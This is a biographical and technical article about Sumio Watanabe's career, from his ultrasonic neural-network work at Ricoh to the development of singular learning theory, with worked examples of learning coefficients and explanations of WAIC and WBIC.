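# Sumio Watanabe: Career and the Making of Singular Learning Theory

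## Education, posts and the problem that neural networks posed

Sumio Watanabe, a mathematician born in Japan in March 1959, founded singular learning theory, which describes how neural networks and other models with redundant parameters learn from data. The formulas of classical statistics depend on the assumption that one setting of a model's parameters fits best and every nearby setting fits worse. Neural networks break that assumption, so Watanabe turned to algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define, to find out how such models behave.

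### Physics, mathematics and Ricoh

Watanabe's online curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Tokyo in March 1982 and a master's degree in mathematical science from Kyoto University in March 1984. The next entry is for April 1987, when Watanabe joined Ricoh, the Japanese maker of copiers and cameras, as a researcher. There are no entries for the three years in between.

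Neural networks were becoming popular again, helped by *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1986 book by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. At Ricoh, Watanabe worked with Masahide Yoneyama on a robot eye that used sound instead of light. They tried ultrasound because work with television cameras had not yet produced a particularly effective method. Their chapter *An Ultrasonic Robot Eye Using Neural Networks* (1991) cites the 1986 book and a 1988 paper of their own, so the project was under way within about a year and a half of Watanabe's arrival.

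A patent for a similar device, *Three-dimensional object imaging method and system* on Google Patents, cites a 1989 paper by Watanabe and colleagues as earlier work and describes the steps in detail. A transmitter emits bursts of sound at 40 and 41 kilohertz. A square grid of receivers picks up the echoes, and a computer reconstructs an acoustic hologram at each frequency. The phase difference between the two holograms gives the object's height at each point. The picture is crude, since an eight-by-eight grid of receivers yields an image of eight by eight pixels. A three-layer neural network takes this picture as its input. It has one output unit for each kind of object, and backpropagation, the standard training procedure, adjusts its connections on examples whose kind is already known. Sound has the advantage of working on metal and transparent objects, and one proposed use is telling apart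 150 kinds of empty bottle in a supermarket.

Watanabe and Yoneyama (1992), both at Ricoh, described a more complete system of their own in *An ultrasonic visual sensor for three-dimensional object recognition using neural networks*. Ultrasound supplied an initial three-dimensional image, and neural networks then identified the object's category, estimated its location and improved the image.

Tokyo Institute of Technology granted Watanabe a doctorate in engineering on 31 January 1993 for a thesis based on this work, *シンケイ カイロモウ エンヨウ チョウオンパ エイゾウホウ ニ ヨル 3ジゲン ブッタイ ニンシキ* (roughly, "Three-dimensional object recognition by neural-network-aided ultrasonic imaging"). The thesis number includes the character 乙, which marks a doctorate that a Japanese university confers for a thesis alone, without a doctoral course. This is consistent with Watanabe having stayed at Ricoh throughout.

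The bottle-sorting patent gives no rule for choosing the number of units in the middle, or hidden, layer, which "may be determined appropriately". With too few units a network cannot represent the pattern in the data, and with too many it tends to fit the noise as well. An engineer can choose the number by trial and error, but the choice is a statistical question, and Watanabe's papers from these years move towards it. Another conference paper with Yoneyama, *An ultrasonic 3D object recognition method based on the unified neural network theory* (1992), already combined the sensor with a general theory of networks. A year later, still at Ricoh, Watanabe addressed the choice of size directly in *An Optimization Method of Layered Neural Networks based on the Modified Information Criterion*.

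An information criterion is a score for comparing models that combines how badly a model fits the data with a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. Because that number is a whole number, researchers usually train a network of each size separately and compare the scores. Watanabe's 1993 method replaced the criterion with a smooth function of the parameters, which ordinary training can minimise, and gradually changed that function back towards the usual criterion during training. One run could then find both the size of the network and its parameters. The method kept the penalty from conventional statistics.

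The other close collaborator from Ricoh was Kenji Fukumizu, who arrived with a mathematics degree from Kyoto and, according to the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *Biography*, worked in the company's research and development department from April 1989 to December 1997. In *Probabilistic design of layered neural networks based on their unified framework*, Watanabe and Fukumizu (1995) observed that a neural network is a probability density function with parameters, and used this to derive three ways of designing networks. The observation puts neural networks in the same class as every other statistical model, so one can ask the usual statistical questions about them and see where the usual answers fail. In the same year Watanabe gave a conference paper, *A generalized bayesian framework for neural networks with singular fisher information matrices* (1995), which was one of the first steps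 towards the later theory.

Tokyo Institute of Technology asks lecturers to state in their syllabuses how their practical experience bears on the course. In the entry for *Statistical Learning Theory*, Watanabe (2021) wrote that eight years in a company had shown that "what was said to be practical in the world was useless at all". Watanabe credited modern mathematics with helping to build new theory, along with a habit of mind that comes only from proving theorems one by one. The entry does not name the company, but the period from April 1987 to April 1995 is exactly eight years. The remark should probably be discounted somewhat, because Watanabe wrote it a quarter of a century later, in a syllabus that repeatedly cautions students that the course is no easy introduction. The 1993 paper had also presented its method as practical, and anyone building a recognition system has to decide how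 large to make a network.

### Gifu and Tokyo

Watanabe left Ricoh in April 1995 to become an associate professor in the department of electronic and computer engineering at Gifu University. Watanabe moved to Tokyo Institute of Technology at the same rank in April 1997, became a full professor there in December 2001, and held that post until retirement.

The university reorganised itself more than once in that time, so Watanabe's papers and grants list several affiliations. The entry *Watanabe Sumio* in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) places Watanabe at the Precision and Intelligence Laboratory (精密工学研究所) from 1997 to 2009, in the interdisciplinary graduate school of science and engineering from 2011 to 2015, and in the School of Computing from 2016. There, Watanabe taught in the Department of Mathematical and Computing Science. Algebraic geometry was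 an unusual subject for the Precision and Intelligence Laboratory, whose other members included the developers of an ultra-precise screw-grinding machine and of the surface-emitting semiconductor laser.

Watanabe's grants roughly show the direction of his work. The grant database KAKEN lists seven projects that he led. The earliest, from 1997 to 1999, concerned solvable models. The next five, which ran from 2000 to 2019 with one short break, all have geometry in their titles. The grants were small; for example, *Establishment of Algebraic Geometrical Methods in Statistical Learning Theory*, which ran from 2003 to 2006, received 2.9 million yen over its four years.

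In April 2006 Watanabe received the Ichimura Prize for Science. The official list of winners, *市村学術賞受賞者*, places the award in the "contribution" class and gives the achievement as データ学習システムの解析理論と構造化アルゴリズム, or "analysis theory and structuring algorithms for data-learning systems". Most of the list consists of lasers, magnets, catalysts, sensors and new materials, and the wording of Watanabe's entry emphasises the practical side of the research. In June 2013 Watanabe became a fellow of the IEICE, Japan's Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. The curriculum vitae gives the date of the fellowship but not the grounds for it. Both honours came from engineering, the field of Watanabe's degree and most of the early publications, although the work had long since become mathematics.

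Japanese national universities retire their professors at 65. Watanabe reached that age in March 2024 and became professor emeritus in April. Some outdated online biographies still describe Watanabe as a professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology, which took the name Institute of Science Tokyo in October 2024. Watanabe's current home page lists the titles of professor emeritus of the renamed university and visiting senior researcher at RIKEN, the national research institute.

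### One small network

The mathematics behind this career needs a handful of terms, and a network with a single hidden unit is enough to explain them. Its input is a number x and its output is

a · tanh(bx),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero. The numbers a and b are the parameters: b sets how steeply the unit responds to its input, and a sets how strongly the unit affects the output. Real measurements are noisy, so suppose that an observed value y equals this output plus random noise that follows a bell curve of variance 1. Each pair (a, b) then fixes a probability p(y | x, a, b) for every possible observation, which is what it means to treat a network as a probability density with parameters. A *learning machine* is any statistical model of this sort, with adjustable parameters that somebody fits to data.

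Watanabe's theory is mainly about Bayesian learning, in which fitting means redistributing belief over all the parameters at once. The *prior* φ(a, b) is a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. It might, for instance, spread belief evenly over the square in which a and b both lie between −1 and 1. After n observations, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*:

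posterior(a, b) ∝ φ(a, b) · p(y₁ | x₁, a, b) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, a, b).

Pairs that made the observed data probable gain weight and the others lose it. To predict a new y, the machine averages the predictions of all the pairs, each with its posterior weight. Write p*(y | x) for this averaged prediction and q(y | x) for the true distribution that produces the data. The *generalization error* is the relative entropy between them,

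G = average over new x of ∫ q(y | x) log [ q(y | x) / p*(y | x) ] dy,

which is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. It measures performance on new data, as opposed to the data that the machine has already seen.

Now suppose that the true output is zero, so that x has no influence on y and every observation is pure noise. Which parameters are correct? For two bell curves of variance 1 whose centres lie a distance m apart, the relative entropy is m²/2. The loss of a given pair, meaning the relative entropy between the truth and the network with those parameters, is therefore

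K(a, b) = ½ · average over x of a² tanh²(bx).

The loss is zero whenever a = 0, because the unit's response never reaches the output, and whenever b = 0, because tanh(0) = 0. Otherwise the loss is positive, provided that the inputs are not all zero. So the pairs (0, 0.7), (0, −0.2) and (0.5, 0) all describe the truth perfectly, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The correct parameters form a cross consisting of the two axes of the (a, b) plane.

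By contrast, when the true output is zero and the inputs vary, a straight line with output a + bx fits exactly only at a = 0 and b = 0. A model is *regular* if, like the straight line, it has a single best parameter around which the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise it is *singular*. Statisticians measure this curvature with the Fisher information matrix. For the small network, the matrix is degenerate everywhere on the cross, since a step along either arm leaves the loss at zero. At the centre, where the arms meet, the whole matrix is zero, because the loss near the centre is approximately a²b² times a constant and has no quadratic part.

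The difference in size is large. For the straight line, one part in 20,000 of the same square gives an output within 0.01 of the truth for every input between −1 and 1. For the tanh unit, the share is more than 5 per cent, because every pair whose product ab is smaller than 0.01 in absolute value qualifies, and those pairs fill a band along both arms of the cross. Both models have two parameters, so a penalty that only counts parameters is the same for both.

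Much of classical theory assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around a single best parameter. In such a regular model, the posterior concentrates around that parameter as the sample size n grows, and takes the form of a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The standard estimates of generalization error and the penalties in conventional information criteria are derived from this bell curve. In the small network, the posterior instead concentrates around a cross-shaped set of parameters, so these derivations do not apply.

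A true output of exactly zero is arguably a special case. If the truth were 2 · tanh(x), only the pairs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) would fit, each at the bottom of its own bowl, and classical methods would work well enough near either. Fukumizu (1998), *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, draws the same distinction between regular cases, where the network is the same size as the true function, and cases where it has surplus hidden units. In Fukumizu's experiments, training on the whole data set at once led to strong overtraining when there were surplus units.

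But the special case is hard to avoid. Anyone choosing the number of hidden units is comparing networks, some of which may well have more units than they need. Even deciding whether one unit is better than none requires knowing how the network behaves when the true output is zero, where the classical formulas fail. A true output that is very small but not zero causes much the same difficulty, since it cannot be distinguished from zero with a moderate amount of data. The KAKEN summary of Watanabe's 2003–2006 project also counts normal mixtures, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks and reduced rank regressions among the singular machines. Watanabe (2010), in the invited talk *代数幾何と学習理論への入門と新展開*, told students that many of the learning models in information science fail the regularity conditions.

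## How questions about neural networks led to singular learning theory

Watanabe traces the theory back to a question people were asking when *Parallel Distributed Processing* appeared in 1986: how do a network's parameters come to represent the outside world as it learns from examples? The book addressed this case by case, describing the networks that formed for various tasks. Watanabe thinks research has made little progress on the question in the forty years since, and he hopes singular learning theory will be a first step.

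In a simple model such as the straight line a + bx, the parameter b is the slope, and a statistician can estimate it and attach a margin of error. The margin of error usually comes from inverting the Fisher information matrix, but this matrix cannot be inverted for the tanh unit when the true output is zero.

### Where the old statistics broke down

Others had run into this problem before Watanabe. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, date the earliest remarks to 1939, when Harold Hotelling and Hermann Weyl wrote about mixtures of bell curves. A mixture model describes data as coming from several overlapping groups. If two of the groups have the same centre, the share of the data in each can be anything, much as b can be anything when a is zero.

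To decide whether data come from one group or two, a statistician takes the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two models. In a regular model, twice the logarithm of this ratio approaches a known distribution as the data accumulate, and the statistician uses that distribution to set a cutoff. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that for normal mixtures the ratio can instead grow without limit.

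For neural networks, Amari and colleagues credit Katsuyuki Hagiwara, Naohiro Toda and Shiro Usui. In 1993 the three tried to use Akaike's information criterion, the standard score at the time, to choose the size of a network. People had complained for years that it chose badly for networks, and Hagiwara's group traced the fault to the singular structure of the model. The econometrician Halbert White had already pointed out in 1989 that a network's information matrix may have no inverse, but Hagiwara's group was the first to link that defect to the failure of a method in everyday use.

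Watanabe knew of the defect too. In a short passage of the 1993 paper on network size, Watanabe concedes that nobody can derive Akaike's criterion when a network has surplus hidden units. The paper's method avoided the problem by pruning the network until the matrix was no longer singular. About two years later, Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* gave the exact condition for a network with one hidden layer: the matrix is singular if and only if some hidden unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its output doesn't depend on its inputs, if its output has no effect on the network's output, or if it duplicates another unit up to a change of sign. The full proof came out in 1996. Fukumizu also dealt with redundant units by removing them during training.

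Both Ricoh researchers at first treated the singular case as something to avoid, although the choice of network size depends on it. As late as 1999, Fukumizu wrote in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* that little was known about how a network's best-fitting parameters behave when a smaller network would be enough.

### From the loss to the learning coefficient

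Watanabe measured how much room the good parameter values take up instead of trying to find the value of each parameter. He proved the central theorem in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, a seven-page conference paper that appeared in 2000.

Write w for all the parameters together. The excess loss K(w) is the amount by which the average loss at w exceeds the lowest loss that the model can reach. If the model contains the truth, this is the same K as in the one-unit network. The theorem concerns the *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that model and prior together give to the data:

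F = −log ∫ p(data | w) φ(w) dw.

A lower free energy means a better account of the data. The free energy also gives the generalization error, because a Bayesian machine assigns the next observation a probability equal to the ratio of two of these integrals, the one with n + 1 observations over the one with n. On average, the generalization error is the increase in free energy from one more observation, minus the entropy S of the true distribution, which is the uncertainty that no model can remove.

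Since the data are random, F is random as well. Watanabe trapped its average between two versions of a simpler quantity that does not involve the data,

F₀(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The average free energy minus nS is at most F₀(n) and at least F₀(n/2) minus a constant. F₀ grows like a logarithm, and halving n changes a logarithm only by a constant, so the two bounds grow at the same rate.

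The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly the share of the prior in the region where K is below 1/n. For the straight line, K behaves like a² + b², the region is an ellipse, and its share shrinks like 1/n. For the tanh unit, K behaves like a²b², the region is a cross-shaped band, and its share shrinks only like (log n)/√n. The problem is to find this rate when K is complicated and the set of correct parameters crosses itself in many dimensions.

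Watanabe extracted the rate from a zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z the integrand is infinite wherever K is zero, and as z moves to the left there comes a point −λ at which the integral itself diverges. The more room there is near the correct parameters, the sooner this happens, so λ is smaller for a roomier model. Mathematicians call such a point a pole, and a pole has an order m that measures how sharply the function blows up there. A pole of order m at −λ means that the share of the prior with K below a small number ε behaves like ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1). Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives

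F₀(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, or real log canonical threshold, and m is its *multiplicity*.

What remains is to find the pole, and for that Watanabe used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, on the resolution of singularities. It guarantees new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which any analytic K becomes a plain product of powers. The coordinates come in patches, and within each patch

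K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · … · u_d^(2k_d).

The prior, together with the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume, becomes |u₁|^(h₁) · … · |u_d|^(h_d) times a positive function. The integral then splits into one-dimensional pieces. Each behaves like the integral of u^(2kz + h) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2kz + h + 1) and becomes infinite at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates and patches. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in any single patch that share this value. K has many resolutions, and all of them give the same λ and m.

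Most of this machinery already existed. Israel Gel'fand had introduced zeta functions of this type, and Michael Atiyah had used Hironaka's theorem in 1970 to split such integrals into single-variable ones. Joseph Bernstein and Mikio Sato supplied another method, which uses the fact that for every analytic K there are a differential operator D and a polynomial b(z) such that D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z. This identity lets one extend the zeta function leftwards past the point where the integral diverges. Watanabe credits Sato, Bernstein, Jan-Erik Björk and Masaki Kashiwara with proving that D and b exist and that the zeros of b are negative rational numbers, so λ is rational too. Watanabe himself recognized that the loss of a learning machine is a function of exactly this kind, and proved that the result holds despite the randomness of the data.

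### What the theorem gives for small networks

The one-unit network needs no change of coordinates, since a²b² is already a product of powers. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives (0 + 1)/2, and therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the prior is uniform over the square and K = a²b², the zeta function is exactly 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order two at −1/2.

The straight line needs a change of coordinates because its loss, a² + b², is a sum. Substituting a = u and b = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches area by a factor of |u|, so k = 1 and h = 1 for the coordinate u. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This agrees with the general rule that regular models have λ = d/2 and m = 1, where d is the number of parameters.

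At n = 1,000, the straight line's complexity term is log 1,000, or about 6.9. The tanh unit's is ½ log 1,000 − log log 1,000, or about 1.5. The formula leaves out a constant, but it is small in this example. Calculating F₀ in full gives 2.1 for a²b² and 7.1 for a² + b². A criterion based on the number of parameters would also add 6.9 for the tanh unit, and would therefore tend to select networks that are too small.

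The Bayesian generalization error is approximately λ/n, which at n = 1,000 is 0.0005 for the tanh unit and 0.001 for the line. A further term, −(m − 1)/(n log n), shrinks so slowly that it still lowers the tanh figure to below 0.0004.

With two hidden units the geometry becomes harder. For a · tanh(bx) + c · tanh(dx), again with a true output of zero, the loss near the origin behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)². Watanabe's paper resolves the singularity with the substitution a = p, b = q³s − qrs, c = prs, d = q. Both brackets then contain the factor pq³s, so the loss is p²q⁶s² times a positive function, and the substitution scales volume by |pq³s|. The ratios are 1 for p, 4/6 for q and 1 for s, so λ = 2/3 and m = 1. A regular model with four parameters has λ = 2. Adding the second hidden unit raises λ only from 1/2 to 2/3.

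If the prior is positive everywhere, a singular model can't do worse than a regular one on this measure. Near any correct parameter, an analytic K rises no faster than some quadratic function, so the parameters below a given loss fill at least as much volume as they would in a regular model, and λ is at most d/2.

### The papers from 1998 to 2001

Watanabe developed the theorem over about three years. A 1998 Japanese paper on Bayesian estimation in layered models, published in English in 2000, showed that the posterior of such a model approaches a shape quite unlike a bell curve. It also gave the polynomial for the two-unit network. The general formula for the free energy followed in 1999, with a proof that covered every analytic model containing the true distribution.

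That last condition is unrealistic, and Watanabe relaxed it in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (2001) by assuming that no network of the chosen size reproduces the truth exactly. Each number k of hidden units gives a misfit term proportional to the sample size n and a complexity term λ(k) log n. Up to a constant, the free energy is no larger than the smallest sum of these terms over k. The best k is small when there are few data and rises as data accumulate, so a large network can predict like a small one until there is enough evidence for more structure.

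The same paper made the theory easier to apply, because even a partial resolution gives an upper bound on λ. In a network with ten inputs and one output, each surplus hidden unit adds at most 1/2 to λ, whereas its twelve parameters would add 6 if the model were regular.

The paper also found that the advantage depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a traditional choice for expressing no opinion, is zero at the singular parameters. Using it raises λ back to d/2 in these networks. Watanabe recommended this prior for identifying the true model but advised against it for prediction.

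Watanabe (2001), in *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, presented the theory at full length, in 35 pages of *Neural Computation*. The remaining gap was that the early papers had derived λ/n by assuming that the generalization error has a regular expansion in n. Without that assumption, the growth rate of a total does not determine the size of each increment. Watanabe, in *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, listed a rigorous derivation among the next year's tasks. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, states the completed result, with a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n.

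The report for 2000 also states that Watanabe originated this line of research and did not import it from abroad. Grant reports tend to present their own work favorably, but Amari and colleagues also name Watanabe as the first to study the effect of singularities in Bayesian inference. The people who had found the original failure were close by, and papers by Hagiwara, Watanabe and Fukumizu appear in one list in the Institute of Statistical Mathematics' *平成12(2000)年度 一般研究2実施報告書*, a joint research report for the same year.

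### The conditions behind the results

Hironaka's theorem applies because the excess loss K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Smoothness alone is not enough. For example, exp(−1/w²) is smooth but flatter at zero than any power of w, so no change of coordinates turns it into a product of powers. If K had this form, the complexity term would grow like ½ log log n and there would be no positive λ. Networks of tanh units give an analytic K, but the rectified linear unit, common in modern networks, has a kink at zero and needs separate treatment.

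The parameters must also lie in a closed and bounded set, so that finitely many patches cover it and a smallest ratio exists. Without this condition, Watanabe could still prove the upper bound on the free energy, but not the matching lower bound.

The condition of *relatively finite variance* matters when the model does not contain the true distribution. Let K(w) be the average difference between the log-probabilities that a best parameter and another parameter w give to one observation. The condition requires the average squared difference to be at most a fixed multiple of K(w). It fails if two different distributions in the model tie for the best fit to the truth. K is then zero at both, but on any given sample of n observations one fits better by chance, typically by an amount of order √n. This is much larger than a term of order log n, so the free energy follows a different law.

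The restriction to Bayesian learning is probably the most important one in practice. The generalization error is small because Bayesian learning averages over the whole large region of good parameters. Ordinary training ends at a single point, so λ/n does not describe the error of a network trained this way. The same singularities can be harmful when learning selects a single best-fitting point, as Hartigan had shown for mixtures and Fukumizu for overtrained networks.

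Even with Bayesian learning, a singular model can lose its advantage over a regular one when the true distribution is close to a singularity but not on it. Watanabe and Amari studied this case in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003), assuming that the relative entropy between the true distribution and the singular distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If three or fewer parameters connect the inputs to the hidden units, the singular model has a larger generalization error than the corresponding regular model for some of these true distributions. With more than three, its error is smaller for all of them.

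## The books, the criteria and the research group

By 2001 Watanabe had shown how a singular model's error depends on the learning coefficient λ, but few people could use the result. The proofs were spread over papers in two languages and drew on mathematics that most statisticians never study. λ also depends on the true distribution, which statisticians don't know. Watanabe wrote books to set out the theory and devised two scores, WAIC and WBIC, that statisticians can compute from data without knowing λ.

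### The books

Watanabe's first textbooks were in Japanese. NII's grant database lists *学習システムの理論と実現* (roughly, "Theory and Realisation of Learning Systems"), which he wrote with six others in 2005. The six included his Ricoh colleague Fukumizu, the mathematician Miki Aoyagi, and Hagiwara, whose group had traced the failure of Akaike's criterion to singularities. Watanabe alone wrote *代数幾何と学習理論* ("Algebraic Geometry and Learning Theory", 2006) and *ベイズ統計の理論と方法* ("Theory and Methods of Bayesian Statistics", 2012). Each is about 200 pages long and, judging by its title, was a forerunner of a book in English.

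The first English book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (Cambridge University Press, 2009), contains the proofs. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, takes one theorem after another from it, and the numbering shows how the argument runs. In chapter 2 Watanabe proves that λ is the same whichever resolution of singularities one uses. Chapter 4 deals with how fast the volume of nearly correct parameters shrinks, and chapter 5 with the randomness of the data. Chapter 6 brings these together in a standard form for K_n, the excess loss on the n observations in hand:

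K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − (1/√n) · u^k · ξ_n(u).

Here u^k means the product u₁^(k₁) · … · u_d^(k_d), and ξ_n is a random function that approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. The noise term contains the factor u^k, so it shrinks as the parameters approach the correct set, and the geometry still controls the result. The 2001 theorem had given only the average free energy over all possible data sets. With the standard form, Watanabe could describe the free energy of a single data set, which is what a statistician has in practice.

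*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (CRC Press, 2018) is a 300-page account of Bayesian statistics in general. It covers the regular case first and singular models later, and has chapters on sampling and on information criteria. The prior has a different role here from the one in older textbooks, where it expresses what somebody believes before seeing the data. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, Watanabe (2022) calls both the model and the prior "fictional candidates". If both are candidates, a statistician needs a way to compare them, which the two criteria provide.

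### WAIC

A model's *training loss* T is the average of −log p*(X) over the observations it has learned from, where p* is the Bayesian prediction. Its *generalization loss* G is the same average over new observations. G is what matters, but only T is available, and T is too low because the model has already seen those observations. In the 2024 review, Watanabe gives the size of the gap. If L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach, then on average, up to terms smaller than 1/n,

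G = L₀ + λ/n and T = L₀ + (λ − 2ν)/n.

The gap is 2ν/n, where ν is the *singular fluctuation*. To estimate it, take one observation X_i and ask how much log p(X_i | w) varies as the parameters w range over the posterior. Add up these variances over all n observations and call the sum V. The average of V approaches 2ν as n grows, so V/n can fill the gap:

WAIC = T + V/n.

The coefficient λ no longer appears in the formula because T already contains λ/n. Researchers can therefore compute WAIC using only parameter samples from the posterior, without resolving a singularity or knowing the true distribution.

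The simplest example is a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean. V is very close to 1, so WAIC adds about 1/n to the training loss. Akaike's criterion adds d/n, where d is the number of parameters, also 1 here. In any regular model that contains the truth, ν equals d/2 and the two criteria agree for large n. They differ for the tanh unit with a true output of zero. Near the centre of the cross, the unit's output is approximately abx, so the posterior in effect varies only through the product ab. In the limit, ν is 1/2, and WAIC adds 1/n while Akaike's criterion adds 2/n.

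Statisticians already estimated G by *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which predicts each observation from all the others and averages the losses. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that WAIC and cross-validation agree for large n, in singular models as well as regular ones. The proof starts from the fact that removing X_i from the data amounts to dividing the posterior by p(X_i | w). If E denotes an average over the posterior, the cross-validation loss is the average over i of log E[1/p(X_i | w)], while T is the average of −log E[p(X_i | w)]. Expanding both logarithms in powers of log p(X_i | w) shows that the two losses differ by V/n plus terms of order 1/n². WAIC and cross-validation therefore agree on each data set, not only on average.

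A second theorem in the same paper shows a limitation of both methods. They are right on average, but from sample to sample their estimates move in the opposite direction to the generalization error. On any large data set, the generalization error and the cross-validation error add up to about 2λ/n, which is fixed for a given n. In the bell-curve example, suppose the sample average misses the true mean by z/√n. The generalization error is then about z²/(2n) and the cross-validation error about 1/n − z²/(2n), so a larger miss makes the prediction worse but improves the score.

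### The objection from cross-validation

Many statisticians read the W in WAIC as "Watanabe" and call it the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry use both this name and "widely applicable information criterion". They consider WAIC an improvement on the then-popular deviance information criterion (DIC), which depends on a single estimate of the parameters and can give a negative "effective number of parameters". But they recommend a form of cross-validation over WAIC.

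Their objection concerns samples of ordinary size. The terms that separate WAIC from cross-validation vanish as n grows, but they can be large when the prior is weak or a few observations have a strong influence. WAIC then stays too close to the training loss, making the model look better than it is. Vehtari and colleagues suggest, based on simulations, distrusting WAIC if any single observation contributes more than 0.4 to V. In the bell-curve example, an observation r standard deviations from the sample average contributes about r²/n. An observation two standard deviations out therefore reaches the limit in a sample of ten, but in a sample of a hundred it would have to be more than six out.

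Cross-validation also has a numerical problem. Refitting the model n times takes a lot of computation, so people usually reweight the existing posterior samples by 1/p(X_i | w), and a few samples with enormous weights can dominate the result. The paper's remedy is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for heavy tails, to the largest 20 per cent of the weights and replace them with smoothed values. The fit also yields a number k that measures how heavy the tail is. If k is above 0.7, the user should refit the model without that observation or try another method. WAIC's warning sign has no comparable theory behind it, which is a good practical reason to prefer the smoothed method. The R package loo, which accompanied the paper, computes both.

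Watanabe's 2018 book and his 2021 paper, *Information criteria and cross validation for Bayesian inference in regular and singular cases*, treat cross-validation and WAIC as tools that rest on different assumptions. In regression, where a model predicts an output Y from an input X, cross-validation requires the inputs to be independent of one another and the outputs to be independent given the inputs. WAIC requires only the second condition, though Watanabe accepts that it needs a large sample. If an experimenter fixes the doses of a drug at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, leaving out the only measurement at dose 5 forces the model to extrapolate, which is harder than predicting another measurement at one of the five doses. So smoothed cross-validation looks like the better default for modest samples of independent cases, while WAIC looks better when the experimenter has chosen the inputs and the sample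 is large.

### WBIC

WAIC estimates how well a model predicts. The model that gives the data the highest probability is the one with the lowest free energy, and it is often not the best predictor. In regular models, statisticians approximate the free energy with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds (d/2) log n to the total loss of the best-fitting parameters. In a singular model, λ replaces d/2, and λ is unknown.

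Watanabe's solution, which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2013, uses an idea from physics. Raise the probability of every observation to a power β between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. This number is the *inverse temperature*. At β = 1 the result is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. For small β, the total loss averaged over this flattened posterior exceeds that of the best parameter by about λ/β. The free energy exceeds it by about λ log n. The two are equal when β = 1/log n, so

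WBIC = the average of −Σ log p(X_i | w) over the posterior at β = 1/log n.

For 1,000 observations β is about 0.145, so each observation counts for roughly a seventh of its usual weight. The exact way to compute the free energy is to sample at many values of β from 0 to 1, whereas WBIC needs only one. In regular models WBIC agrees with BIC. In singular models it can leave a random error of order √(log n), though this error vanishes in some important cases.

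Watanabe tried WBIC on reduced rank regression, a network with one hidden layer and no tanh. Its output is ABx plus noise, where B maps the inputs to the hidden units and A maps the hidden units to the outputs. The network had six inputs and six outputs, and the true map needed three hidden units. He compared models with one to six hidden units on 100 data sets of 500 observations each, and WBIC picked three every time. The example was easy because the models with too few units fitted far worse.

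The same samples also gave an estimate of λ. The average loss grows like λ/β, so λ is the slope of the average loss against temperature, 1/β, and can be estimated by comparing the loss at two temperatures. For six hidden units, the average estimate was 16.5, compared with the theoretical value of 17 that Aoyagi and Watanabe had worked out in 2005. In a regular model, λ would be half the number of parameters, which here is 36.

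### Aoyagi and the exact coefficients

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one for a whole family of models may be very hard. Miki Aoyagi has found more of these resolutions than anyone else discussed here. In *人工知能×特異点論＝？* ("Artificial intelligence × singularity theory = ?"), written for a talk that was cancelled because of the coronavirus, Aoyagi, whose affiliation is given as the mathematics department of Nihon University's College of Science and Technology, explains why existing mathematics was of limited help. Algebraic geometers mostly work over the complex numbers, where the log canonical threshold never exceeds 1. Learning theory uses real numbers, so the threshold is usually above 1 and some of the standard theorems fail. The singularities also change with the size of the model, so a calculation for one polynomial isn't enough.

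The 2005 result covers reduced rank regression of every size. Let M be the number of inputs, H the number of hidden units, N the number of outputs and r the rank of the true map, meaning the number of hidden units it really needs. If none of these numbers is too large compared with the others, and their sum is even, then

λ = [2(H + r)(M + N) + 2MN − (H + r)² − M² − N²] / 8.

For a network with four inputs, two hidden units, four outputs and a true map of zero, the formula gives λ = (32 + 32 − 4 − 16 − 16)/8 = 28/8 = 3.5. The network has 16 parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 8.

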